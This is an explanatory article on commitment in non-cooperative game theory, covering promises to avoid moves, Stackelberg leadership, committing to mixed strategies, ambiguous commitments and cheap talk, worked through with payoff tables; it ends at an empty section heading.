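# Binding promises and commitments in non-cooperative games

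## What does it mean to promise not to make a move in a game?

In game theory, a commitment is a restriction that a player places on his own choices before a game begins. A firm that builds a small factory cannot flood the market next year. A general who burns the bridge behind his troops cannot order a retreat, and a candidate who pledges to keep taxes under some ceiling has fewer budgets to choose from if the pledge holds. Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006), in *Bilateral Commitment*, give capacity limits, burned bridges and tax pledges as the classical cases. In each case the player commits not to do something but leaves open what he will do instead. The restriction matters because other players see it and adjust, and whether it helps or hurts him depends on how they do so.

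### Games in table form

In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of moves for each player, and a numerical payoff for each player at every combination of moves. Each player wants his own payoff to be as high as possible (on average, where chance plays a part). Osborne (2005) points out in *Strategic and extensive games*, a survey of the basic theory, that each player chooses a move without knowing what the others have chosen, an assumption that the table format hides.

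The economist Ryosuke Ishii introduces commitment with a game in which two players, Row and Column, each choose between the moves a and b. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays b** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column plays a, Row gets 3 from b and 2 from a. If Column plays b, Row gets 1 from b and 0 from a. Row does better with b whatever Column does, so b *strictly dominates* a, and a is a *dominated* move.

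A *best reply* is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other players' strategies. Column's best reply to a is a, which gives him 2 instead of 0, and his best reply to b is b, which gives him 1 instead of 0, so he wants to match Row.

A *strategy profile* names one strategy for each player, and a *Nash equilibrium* is a strategy profile in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. The only Nash equilibrium here is (b,b). At (a,a) Row would switch to b and get 3, at (b,a) Column would switch, and at (a,b) either player would. Yet both players prefer (a,a), where each gets 2, to the equilibrium, where each gets 1. Moving from (b,b) to (a,a) would be a *Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off.

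Some games have no equilibrium if each player must pick a single move with certainty. In Matching Pennies, each of two players shows one side of a coin. Row wins 1 from Column if the sides match, and Column wins 1 from Row if they differ. Whichever sides they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side. A *mixed strategy* instead chooses moves at random with set probabilities. If both players toss their coins, each expects 0 and neither can do better by changing his own odds. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. Some games have several. In an example from Osborne, two players get 2 each if both choose C, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Both (B,B) and (C,C) are equilibria, and in a third equilibrium each player chooses B with probability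 2/3 and expects only 2/3.

The *security level* is the highest expected payoff a player can guarantee himself whatever the others do. In Matching Pennies it is 0, because a player who always shows heads may lose every time, but one who tosses the coin breaks even on average. In Ishii's game Row secures 1 by playing b. Column may get 0 if he plays either move for certain. If he plays a with probability 1/3 and b with probability 2/3, he expects 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 when Row plays a and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 when Row plays b, so his security level is 2/3. No threat can push a rational player below his security level, since he can always play the strategy that guarantees it.

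Suppose that in Ishii's game Row moves first and Column sees the move before he answers. Column's sensible plan is to match Row's move. Row foresees this and plays a, and both get 2. But there is another Nash equilibrium, in which Column plans to answer b no matter what. Row then plays b, which gets him 1 instead of 0, and neither player gains by changing plans alone. Column's plan contains an empty threat, because if Row did play a, Column would give up 2 points by carrying it out. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is an equilibrium of a game with several stages that remains an equilibrium from every point onward, including points that the players never reach. Of these two equilibria, only the one in which Column matches is subgame-perfect.

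### What "non-cooperative" rules out

Nash distinguished cooperative from non-cooperative games. In a cooperative game, the players may communicate and form coalitions, and an umpire enforces their agreements. In a non-cooperative game, each player acts on his own, and Nash's original definition excluded even conversation. Later theorists let the players talk, bargain and make pledges, and treat each of these as a move in the game, but they still assume that no umpire enforces agreements. An agreement in a non-cooperative game therefore holds only if the rules of the game enforce it or each player finds it in his own interest to carry it out.

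So if Row and Column agree to play (a,a), nothing makes them keep the agreement. Row will play b to get 3, and Column, knowing this, will play b as well. An agreement to play (b,b) would hold by itself, because neither player can gain by deviating alone.

Binding promises fit within non-cooperative game theory if the rules give players the power to bind themselves. Bade and her co-authors describe players who "have the power to commit but cannot sign binding agreements". Row can rule out some of Row's own moves, but only Column can rule out Column's. Each player decides from self-interest whether to use this power, as with any other choice, so the game is still non-cooperative.

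### Promises, restricted games and conformity

Let Aᵢ be the set of moves available to player i, so that A₁ is Row's set and A₂ is Column's. A *promise* by player i is a choice of a non-empty subset Xᵢ of Aᵢ, with the pledge to use no move outside it. A player with k moves has 2ᵏ − 1 such subsets to choose from. These range from the whole of Aᵢ, which promises nothing, through subsets that rule out only some moves, to a single move, which commits the player to it completely. If several moves remain, the promise does not oblige the player to use any particular one.

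The *restricted game* is the game the players play after making their promises. It has the same players and payoffs, but each player i now chooses from Xᵢ. Bade and colleagues call it the "induced game". In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) call it a "subgame", which is unrelated to the subgames in "subgame-perfect", and they call giving up moves "disarmament".

In the restricted game, a player's best reply is the best of the moves he still has. Suppose a government's ideal reply to its neighbour's tax rate is 30 per cent, but it has promised not to go above 25. If its payoff falls steadily as its rate moves away from the ideal, which is roughly what Bade and colleagues assume, its best reply is now 25. If its ideal rate had been 20 per cent, the promise would not have changed its best reply.

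A strategy profile *conforms* to a set of promises if no player in it uses a move he promised to avoid. For mixed strategies, this means that each player i gives probability zero to every move outside Xᵢ. *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) also studies a softer kind of promise, in which a player caps the probability of a move without giving it up. For example, a player who has promised to play b with probability at most 0.5 conforms if he plays it with probability 0.4, but not 0.6. This kind of promise is harder to check, because observers can't tell from a single play of b what probability the player gave it. By contrast, anyone who watches the game can see whether a player made a forbidden move, which is why Sauerberg and Oesterheld class promises to avoid moves as "ex post verifiable".

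Whether a profile conforms to a promise depends only on its moves, not on its payoffs. In Ishii's game, (a,b) conforms to a promise by Row to avoid b, even though it gives both players their worst payoff in the table.

Some promises don't need to be binding. *Game Implementation* (2022) defines a "promise-Nash equilibrium" as a collection of strategy sets, one for each player, that no player wants to leave as long as all the others stay inside theirs. If Row and Column both promise to avoid a, they have such a collection, since b is the best reply to b. But if Row promises to avoid b and Column plays a, Row would gain one point by playing b. Row's promise therefore has an effect only if it is *binding*, meaning that Row can no longer break it or would lose more than that one point by doing so.

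### A promise that works

Now add a stage before Ishii's game. Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, studies two-stage games of this form, in which the players first restrict themselves and then play what is left. Both players announce their promises at the same moment, each sees what the other has promised, and the restricted game follows. With two moves each, a player can keep both, keep only a, or keep only b, so there are nine possible restricted games. Solving each of them gives this table of final payoffs:

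| | Column keeps both | Column keeps only a | Column keeps only b |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row keeps both** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Row keeps only a** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row keeps only b** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Row gives up b and Column promises nothing, Row must play a. Column then plays a, which gives him 2 rather than the 0 he would get from b, and Row also gets 2. If Row had kept both moves, or kept only b, Column would have played b and Row would have got 1. If Column had given up b as well, his payoff would still be 2, and if he had given up a, it would be 0. Neither player gains by changing their promise, so this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the two-stage game. Ishii (2022) notes in *Commitment games revisited* that Row reaches this outcome by giving up the dominant move.

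The top and bottom rows of the table are identical. If Row gives up a, nothing changes, because Row was never going to play it. Nash observed that no equilibrium uses a dominated strategy, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that removing a strictly dominated move does not change how people play the rest of the game.

The old outcome, (b,b), also remains an equilibrium outcome. It occurs when both players give up a, and neither can then do better by changing only his own promise. The two-stage game thus has a good equilibrium and a bad one, but the bad one now requires Column to give up a. If both players promise nothing, they still play (b,b), but this is no longer an equilibrium because Row could get 2 by giving up b.

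A strategy profile of the original game is *implementable* if the players play it on the path of an equilibrium of the larger game, in which they first make promises and then choose moves. *Bilateral commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2009) defines the term this way, using subgame-perfect equilibrium and allowing several rounds of promises. In Ishii's game, both (a,a) and (b,b) are implementable, although (a,a) is not a Nash equilibrium.

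### A promise that backfires

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known game in the field. Two suspects can each keep quiet or inform on the other, and each does better by informing, whatever the other does. Informing is "Defect" and keeping quiet, which helps the other suspect, is "Cooperate". Deng and Conitzer give it these payoffs:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
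| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defect strictly dominates Cooperate for both players (4 beats 3, and 1 beats 0). The only equilibrium is mutual defection, where each gets 1, though both would prefer the 3 from mutual cooperation. So far this looks like Ishii's game with a second tempted player.

Suppose Row uses the approach that worked before and promises not to defect. Row must then cooperate, and Column defects because that gives Column 4 instead of 3. Row ends up with 0, which is less than both the 1 Row gets without a promise and Row's security level in the original game. Row can foresee this, so Row does not make the promise.

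Letting both players decide at the same moment whether to give up Defect does not help either. If both do, each gets 3. If only one does, that player gets 0 and the other gets 4. If neither does, each gets 1. These are the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma again, with "promise" in place of "cooperate" and "make no promise" in place of "defect", so the players face the same problem when deciding whether to promise.

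Row's promise succeeds in Ishii's game and fails in the prisoner's dilemma because Column's best replies differ. In both games Row gives up a dominant move, and Row's security level falls from 1 to 0, so Row's payoff depends on Column's choice. In Ishii's game Column wants to match Row if Row plays a, and the promise assures him that Row will. In the prisoner's dilemma Column does better by defecting whatever Row does, so the promise gives him no reason to cooperate.

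Row needs a promise that gives Column a reason to make one too. Suppose she can bind herself to give up Defect if Column also gives it up, and to defect otherwise. Column then gets 3 if he makes his own binding promise and 1 if he does not, so he promises, and both cooperate. Row's promise is *conditional*, meaning that its content depends on what the other players promise or do. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai et al. (2010) show how much conditional promises can achieve in two-player games, and warn that promises that refer to one another can be circular.

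### Two questions in one

A promise not to make a move can be conditional. Digulescu (2016), in *Strategic play in stable marriage problem*, considers a matching market in which suitors propose to partners one after another, while each partner keeps the best offer so far. A suitor can bind himself not to propose to certain partners for as long as some condition holds. For example, he can promise to propose only to his agreed partner, provided that everyone else in his coalition promises not to propose to her. Digulescu notes that any fixed order of proposals is easy to adjust to fit this promise, by moving the agreed partner to the top of the suitor's list.

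The remark raises the general question of whether any strategy profile can be made to conform to a promise. That wording covers two different questions.

Suppose some players have made promises, perhaps on condition that others promise or do something in turn. The *consistency question* is whether at least one strategy profile keeps all of these promises at once. The answer does not depend on the players' payoffs.

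The *incentive question* is whether there are promises that rational players would choose to make and that would lead them to play a given profile, which may be a cell of the table or a pair of mixed strategies. The answer depends on the payoffs and on the rules about who may promise what, in which order, and on what conditions. A profile is implementable if such promises exist.

The prisoner's dilemma shows that an outcome can conform to a set of promises that the players would not want to make. The table shows that mutual cooperation conforms to a pair of plain promises to avoid Defect. Yet neither player would make his half of the pair if he were choosing a plain promise on his own. Digulescu's suitor is in a similar position. He can rewrite his list in a moment, but he still has to decide whether he should want to.

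## How can giving up a move leave a player better off?

If nothing a player does will change how the others act, he cannot gain by giving up a move, because every move he has left was already available to him. So a promise can benefit him only by changing what somebody else does.

In "An Essay on Bargaining" (1956) and *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining on the idea that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, from reviews of the founding textbook of game theory. He then saw it at work for five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

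Suppose an army has a river at its back and one bridge across it. If the enemy attacks, the defender loses 3 by retreating and 5 by fighting, while the enemy gains 3 if the defender retreats and loses 4 if he fights. If there is no attack, both get 0. While the bridge stands, the defender would retreat, so the enemy attacks and the defender ends up with −3. If the defender burns the bridge, he would have to fight. The enemy can work this out, so it stays away and the defender gets 0 without a battle.

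A player can also give up a choice by handing it to someone else. A seller can send an agent with orders to refuse any price below some figure and no authority to change them. The buyer may convince the agent that a lower price is fair and still not get it. Schelling also described a buyer who binds himself with a bet. If a house is worth 20 to the buyer and 16 to the seller, both would accept any price in between. The buyer signs a contract with a third party to forfeit 5 if he pays more than 16.5. Any higher price would then cost him over 21.5 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can take 16.5 or keep the house. Slantchev's lecture notes on international relations, *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment* (2005), treat burning bridges and delegating as ways of reducing one's own freedom of action. The bet leaves the buyer free to pay 17 but makes that worse for him than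 not buying.

Schelling distinguished commitments from threats and promises. A player who makes a plain commitment fixes his own move regardless of what the others do, and in effect moves first. A player who makes a threat or a promise fixes how he will respond to their moves. A shop that commits to selling at a loss if a rival opens next door is making a threat, because it would rather not do so once the rival has opened. Suppose that Column moves first in the prisoner's dilemma. Row's statement "If you cooperate, so will I" is a promise in Schelling's sense, because keeping it gives Row 3 when he could take 4. "If you defect, so will I" is only a warning, because Row would do that anyway. Schelling noted that a threat hurts the player who makes it if it fails, while a promise does so if it succeeds. A player who is sure his threat will work can therefore make it as large as he likes, but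 any extra generosity in a promise that works lowers his own payoff.

The army has ruled out retreat, the shop tolerating its rival, and Row defecting against a cooperator. Slantchev (2014), in *Credible Commitments in Deterrence & Compellence*, rejects the common argument that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more than the player who carries it out. The army example supports him, since the defender would lose 5 in a fight and the enemy only 4, yet the enemy still stays away.

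### Moving first in a duopoly

Two firms sell the same product. Each chooses an output between 0 and 6, the price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If firm 2 makes q₂ units, firm 1 earns q₁ × (12 − q₁ − q₂), which is highest at q₁ = 6 − q₂/2. Similarly, firm 2's best reply to q₁ is 6 − q₁/2. If the firms choose at the same moment, as in *Cournot* competition, the only pair of outputs that are best replies to each other is 4 and 4.

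In *Stackelberg* competition, one firm, the leader, commits to an output, and the follower sees it before choosing its own. If firm 1 leads and commits to q₁, firm 2 produces 6 − q₁/2, the price is 6 − q₁/2, and firm 1 earns q₁ × (6 − q₁/2). Firm 1's earnings are highest at q₁ = 6.

| | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both choose at once** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
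| **Firm 1 commits first** | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |

Firm 1 gains 2 and firm 2 loses 7. Customers also gain, because they buy more at a lower price. Firm 2 makes only 3 units because it knows that firm 1 will make 6, so it would have been better off not knowing.

Firm 1's commitment has to hold even though firm 1 would like to break it. Once firm 2 has settled on 3 units, firm 1 would earn the most by making 4.5, for a profit of 20.25 instead of 18. If firm 2 suspected this, it would make more than 3, and firm 1 would start to lose its advantage. Firm 2 also has to see the commitment, and even a little noise in what it sees can matter. Only one firm can profit in this way, because the price falls to zero if both commit to 6 at once.

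Firm 1 does not have to promise an exact output. It can get the same result by promising only to make at least 6 units. If 6 is also the most it can make, the two promises are identical, so suppose instead that each firm can make up to 12 units, and that the price is zero if total output reaches 12 or more. Firm 1 could then make 7 or 10 without breaking its promise. But its most profitable output is never above 6, even if firm 2 makes nothing, and making more than 6 would lower its profit. Firm 1 will therefore make exactly 6, and firm 2, knowing this, will again make 3.

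A ceiling on output would not help firm 1. A promise never to produce more than 6 would leave both firms producing 4, since firm 1 would not have exceeded 6 anyway. With a ceiling of 3, firm 1 would produce 3, firm 2 would produce 4.5, and firm 1's profit would drop to 13.5. In this market a firm gains by committing to produce more, because its rival responds by producing less.

Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, study leaders who can make only promises of this loose kind. The leader picks one set of outputs from a fixed menu, and then both firms choose their outputs at once, with the leader confined to that set. With the numbers above, suppose the menu contains just two options, "less than x" and "at least x". For any x between 4 and 8, firm 1 can choose the second option, make exactly x and earn at least its Cournot profit of 16. (At x = 8, firm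 2 makes 2 units, the price is 2 and firm 1 earns 16 again.) Bizzotto et al. prove more generally that when the menu divides the leader's range into intervals, the leader earns at least her lowest Cournot payoff and at most her Stackelberg payoff.

### Committing to odds

A player can also commit to a mixed strategy. Consider this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

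Top strictly dominates Bottom, so Row plays Top, Column answers Left, and Row gets 2. If Row gives up Top, Row must play Bottom, so Column answers Right and Row gets 3.

Row can do better still by promising to play Top with probability at most 1/2. Top is still the better move for him, so he will play it as often as the promise allows. Column then gets 1/2 on average from either Left or Right. If Column breaks the tie in Row's favour and plays Right, Row gets 4 half the time and 3 the other half, or 3.5 on average. To avoid relying on a tie, Row can cap the probability of Top at 0.49. Right is then strictly better for Column, and Row gets 3.49 on average.

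In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) uses the same game with each of Row's payoffs one point lower, and warns against confusing commitment to a mixed strategy with a random choice of commitment. Suppose Row tosses a coin to decide whether to commit to Top or Bottom, and lets Column see which it is. Column answers Top with Left and Bottom with Right, so Row gets 2 or 3. The average is 2.5, which is less than the 3 Row gets by giving up Top. For a mixed commitment to work, Column has to know the odds without knowing how the coin landed.

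The extra half point is also fragile, because at a probability of exactly one half, Column loses nothing by playing Left instead, which would cut Row's average from 3.5 to 1.5. According to *Pure or Unstable* (2026), in almost every game the leader's best commitment is stable if it is a single move and unstable if it is a mixture. If it is a mixture, the leader should consider a different one.

Row can reduce the risk that Column plays Left by playing Top well under half the time. If he plays Top with probability p, Column gets 1 − p from Right and p from Left, so Column loses 1 − 2p by playing Left. If Column might carelessly give up as much as 0.2, Row should keep p just under 0.4, which gives him almost 3.4. Promising never to play Top gives Row only 3, but Column would then have to give up a full point to hurt him.

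### Finding the best mixture

In a game with two rows, Row can find the best odds by trial. With more rows, this soon becomes impractical. If Row has ten moves and uses only whole-percentage probabilities, there are over four trillion mixtures to check.

Conitzer and the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm published a much faster method in 2006. It takes Column's possible replies one at a time. For each reply t, it looks for the mixture that gives Row the most among all those to which t is a best reply. Write p(s) for the probability of Row's move s, and u₁ and u₂ for Row's and Column's payoffs. The problem is then to

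- maximise the sum over s of p(s) × u₁(s, t),
- subject to: for every other reply t′, the sum over s of p(s) × [u₂(s, t) − u₂(s, t′)] is at least 0,
- where the probabilities p(s) are not negative and add up to 1.

This is a linear program, in which the objective and constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Computers solve even large ones quickly. Row solves one program for each of Column's moves and keeps the best answer. Some of the programs may have no solution, because no mixture of Row's moves makes the corresponding Column move a best reply.

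In the game above there are two programs. For Left, Row maximises 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p subject to p ≥ 1/2. His best choice is p = 1, which gives him 2. For Right, he maximises 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p subject to p ≤ 1/2. His best choice is p = 1/2, which gives him 3.5. Since 3.5 is more than 2, he should commit to p = 1/2.

By contrast, nobody knows a fast method for finding a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game, and Conitzer reports that computer scientists have good theoretical reasons to expect that none exists.

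### When can commitment hurt?

Matching Pennies shows that committing to a single move can be a mistake. If Row commits to heads and Column sees it, Column shows tails and Row loses 1 every time. If Row commits to tossing the coin, he breaks even on average, because knowing the odds doesn't help Column. In any two-player zero-sum game, the best mixed commitment gives the leader exactly his security level, the same as he gets without commitment.

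von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that in two-player games a leader who can commit to any mixed strategy does at least as well, in equilibrium, as in the simultaneous game. Conitzer gives the intuition. Take any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game and let Row commit to his own part of it. Every move that Column used in that equilibrium is still a best reply. Row's equilibrium payoff is an average over those moves, so at least one of them gives him that much or more. If Column breaks ties in Row's favour, or if Row can tip the balance by adjusting his odds slightly, Row gets at least his old payoff.

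If neither of these holds, Row may face a range of payoffs as leader, depending on how Column breaks ties. By the theorem, this range is at least as good for him as the range of his Nash payoffs.

The theorem also covers *correlated equilibria*. In these, a mediator draws a pair of moves at random from a known distribution and tells each player only his own move, and neither player gains by disobeying. Conitzer and Dmytro Korzhyk gave a short proof of this part by merging the linear programs above into one. Its constraints are the conditions for a correlated equilibrium, except that only Column has to be willing to follow the advice. Removing constraints can't lower a maximum, so Row's best commitment is at least as good for him as any correlated equilibrium.

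Police forces and other defenders use mixed commitments, for example to schedule random patrols, but they often can't tell whether an attacker has studied the odds. Conitzer cites a result for a class of games in which a defender guards targets and an attacker picks one to attack. If any patrol that can guard a group of targets can also guard any subset of them, every optimal mixed commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy for the defender. The defender can therefore use the same schedule whether or not the attacker has studied the odds.

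With three or more players the guarantee no longer holds, because the followers may respond to a commitment by changing how they play against each other. In the following game, the two followers each choose X or Y, and the leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Both followers choose X | Both choose Y | They differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a** | 3; 2 each | 0; 1 each | 0 for everyone |
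| **Leader plays b** | 2; 2 each | 1; −1 each | 0 for everyone |

If all three players choose at once, the only equilibrium is for the leader to play a and both followers to choose X, which gives the leader 3. The followers cannot settle on Y, because the leader would then switch to b, and each follower would want to leave Y. If the leader must instead commit publicly and he commits to a, he can no longer switch, so the followers can safely settle on Y. Each follower then gets 1, and would get 0 by moving alone, while the leader gets 0. Committing to b is safer, because X is then better for each follower whatever the other does, and the leader gets 2. He can raise this to as much as 2.5 by committing to play a up to half the time and b otherwise. If the followers would respond to any heavier use of a by settling on Y, the leader gets less than the 3 he would get without committing, so he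 would rather not commit if he could avoid it.

The comparison with correlated equilibria also changes with three or more players. Conitzer notes that the leader's best commitment may then require more than a mixture of his own moves. The leader may need to correlate all the players' moves by drawing a whole combination at random and telling each follower his part.

### Promising a set or a single strategy

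Deng and Conitzer point out that, against one opponent who makes no promises, promising to avoid certain moves is generally weaker than committing to a single mixed strategy. The argument behind von Stengel and Zamir's theorem shows why. Whatever moves Row rules out, the players end up in some equilibrium of the restricted game. Row could instead have committed to his strategy in that equilibrium and done at least as well, provided Column breaks ties in his favour. In the game with Top and Bottom, Row gets 3 by ruling out a move and 3.5 by committing to the best mixture.

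Bizzotto and colleagues divide the economic literature on promised sets according to why players promise a set of moves instead of a single move. In some models players can't commit to a single move. A firm can build a factory, for instance, but can't bind itself to run it at a given rate. In others, including those of Bade, Haeringer and Renou, players could commit to a single move but keep several so they can punish another player who departs from the plan. That reason applies only if the other player can also make a promise.

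A leader who must commit to a set of outputs from a given menu can end up worse off than with no commitment power. In one of Bizzotto and colleagues' examples, the Cournot output is 5/11, and the leader chooses between two sets. The first contains the outputs above 1/8 and up to 1/3, and the second contains all the others. If she picks the first set, she produces 1/3, the most it allows. If she picks the second, there are two equilibria. In one, both firms produce the Cournot output. In the other, the follower expects the leader to produce only 1/8 and produces a lot. The leader's best reply would be about 0.23, but the second set excludes it, and 1/8 is the best output she has left. If she fears this equilibrium, she picks the first set and earns about 0.08, against 0.12 in the Cournot outcome. This can happen only if best replies react strongly enough to the other firm's output and at least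 one set in the menu is not an interval.

Committing to a set of strategies works better when the followers are cautious. In *The Value of Ambiguous Commitments in Multi-Follower Games* (Collina, Derr and Roth, 2024), a leader commits to a set of mixed strategies without saying how she will choose among them. Each follower then picks the strategy, possibly mixed, with the best worst-case result over that set. Against a single follower, the leader gains nothing from this vagueness. The follower's cautious strategy is one he would play in equilibrium against an enemy choosing from the set, so it must be a best reply to some mixture in the set. The leader can commit to that mixture alone and do at least as well as her worst case under the vaguer promise. Earlier work had found gains from vagueness with one follower, but only by forbidding the follower to mix.

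With two followers the gain can be as large as one likes. Suppose the leader has moves a and b and must play the same move against both followers. She loses whatever they win:

| | Leader plays a | Leader plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **First follower gambles** | 10 | 0 |
| **First follower plays safe** | 1 | 1 |
| **Second follower gambles** | 0 | 10 |
| **Second follower plays safe** | 1 | 1 |

If the leader commits to tossing a coin, both followers gamble, each expects 5, and she loses 10. If she commits to b, the first follower plays safe but the second wins 10, and she loses 11. No single mixture she could commit to brings her expected loss below 10. If she leaves her choice entirely open, though, each follower sees that gambling might bring him nothing and takes the safe 1, so she loses only 2. The difference grows without limit as the prize of 10 is raised.

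If the leader could make a separate commitment to each follower, she could promise b to the first and a to the second, and would again lose 2 without needing to be vague. Collina and colleagues prove that vagueness towards all the followers at once never beats separate commitments when the leader's loss is always the follower's gain, but it can in other games. For example, suppose the followers' payoffs stay the same, but the leader earns 1 when the first follower plays safe and she plays a, and 1 when the second plays safe and she plays b. If she stays vague towards both, they both play safe and she earns 1 whichever move she makes. With separate commitments, she must play b at least nine times in ten to make the first follower play safe, and a at least nine times in ten to make the second play safe, so she earns at most 0.1 from each.

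One practical example is an airport that faces several kinds of attack and can check for only one each day. If it publishes the odds of each check, it has to make each probability high enough to deter the corresponding kind of attacker. If it says only that it might check for any of them, every cautious attacker has to allow for the possibility that the airport is running the check that would catch him.

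The leader gains only if the followers are that cautious. In the game with the two followers, leaving everything open is the same as promising nothing. In the ordinary equilibrium of that game, the followers correctly anticipate the leader's odds, both gamble, and she loses 10. Collina and colleagues point to experiments in which people facing ambiguity guard against the worst case. But an attacker who watched the airport for a few months could work out how often it made each check, and would no longer have to assume the worst.

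## Can an announcement that binds nobody change what is played?

The general who burned his bridge kept the enemy away because he could no longer retreat. If he had left the bridge standing and only announced that he would fight, he would still have preferred to retreat, and the enemy, knowing this, would have attacked. Game theorists call such an announcement *cheap talk*. It binds nobody and does not directly change any payoff. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that it can still matter, because people respond to what they hear and their responses affect payoffs.

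A binding promise removes moves from the game, and the restricted game may have equilibria that the original lacked. Cheap talk, which binds nobody, removes no moves, so after everyone has spoken in public the players still face the original game. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium they must then play one of its Nash equilibria, whatever they said. Ishii's game has only one, (b,b), so Row gains nothing by announcing that he will play a.

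In a game with several equilibria, talk can affect which one the players reach, but it doesn't have to. If listeners ignore all announcements, speakers may as well talk at random, and listeners are then right to ignore them. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, explains that such *babbling* equilibria always exist. The standard ways of weeding out implausible equilibria don't remove them, because they compare only payoffs and messages have no direct effect on payoffs. Farrell and Rabin, however, find babbling absurd between people who share a language. They expect a listener to start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to mislead him.

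### Two tests of an announced intention

An announced intention is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. This holds when the announced move and the listener's best reply to it form a Nash equilibrium. An announcement is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and not when it is false.

In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Susan and Roberto want to have dinner together. Each gets 3 if they meet at any of three good restaurants and 1 if they meet at the poor diner by the railway station. If they miss each other, anyone at the diner gets −2 and anyone elsewhere gets 0. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." If Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. If she were really going to Eatery 3, she would not want him waiting at Eatery 2. The announcement therefore passes both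 tests, and they get 3 each. If they could not talk, they might go to the diner because it is the obvious place to meet, and get only 1 each. Schelling found that Grand Central Station was similarly obvious to people who had forgotten to say where in New York they would meet.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Row's announcement "I will cooperate" fails both tests. If Column believed it and cooperated, Row would get 4 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. Row also wants Column to cooperate whether Row plans to cooperate or defect.

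The economist Robert Aumann put forward a harder case in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). In Farrell and Rabin's version, two hunters each decide whether to hunt stag, which takes both of them, or rabbits:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt rabbits. Both hunters prefer the first, but it is riskier. If p is the probability that Calliope hunts stag, Artemis expects 9p from stag and 8p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + p from rabbits, so stag is better for her only if p is above 7/8.

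Suppose Artemis announces that she will hunt stag. The announcement is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis does better by hunting stag, which gets her 9, than by hunting rabbits, which gets her 8. But it is not self-signalling. If Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she gets 8 when Calliope hunts stag and 7 when Calliope doesn't, so she would still make the announcement to get Calliope to hunt stag. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

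Joseph Farrell replied in 1988 that this depends on when Artemis decides what to hunt. If she has already decided to hunt rabbits, she will say "stag" anyway, and Aumann is right. If she speaks before deciding, her choice depends on what she expects Calliope to do. If she is confident that Calliope believed her, her best move is to hunt stag. Calliope can follow the same reasoning, so the announcement may reassure them both even though a liar could have made it. Farrell and Rabin see the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk will do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate.

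Invitations to collude raise the same problem. In the duopoly described earlier, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16. If each made 3 units, half of what a monopolist would make, each would earn 18. One firm might propose that both cut their output to 3 and return to 4 permanently if either cheats. If the firms care enough about future profits, this plan is an equilibrium of the repeated market, so the proposal is self-committing. But a firm that plans to keep making 4 would also want its rival to accept, because it would earn 20 until the rival noticed. By Aumann's argument, such proposals are harmless. Antitrust law still discourages them, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense support the law.

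### When both players talk

So far only one player has spoken. Suppose Pat and Chris want to spend the evening together. If both go to the opera, Pat gets 2 and Chris gets 1. If both go to the boxing match, Pat gets 1 and Chris gets 2. If they go to different places, both get 0. When only Pat speaks, she says "opera", which passes both tests, and they meet there. When they speak at the same moment, Pat may say "opera" and Chris "boxing", and the announcements then don't settle where they will meet.

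In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987), the players are firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one of them, and their payoffs have the same form as Pat and Chris's. Farrell assumed that the players act on the first pair of announcements that fit together and ignore all others, and that nothing marks out one player as the one who should give way. Without talk, Pat and Chris would each choose their own favourite with probability 2/3 and have an expected payoff of 2/3. One round of announcements raises that payoff to 0.93, and two rounds raise it to 0.996. No number of rounds can raise it above 1, which is what each gets by going along with the other's favourite.

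Tossing a coin would give each member of the couple 1.5 on average, and they could do the same by talk alone. Each would call out "odd" or "even" at the same moment, and they would go to the opera if the calls matched and to the boxing if they differed. Farrell and Rabin doubt that couples behave like this and expect each person to argue for the evening he or she prefers.

### Aumann's claim in the laboratory

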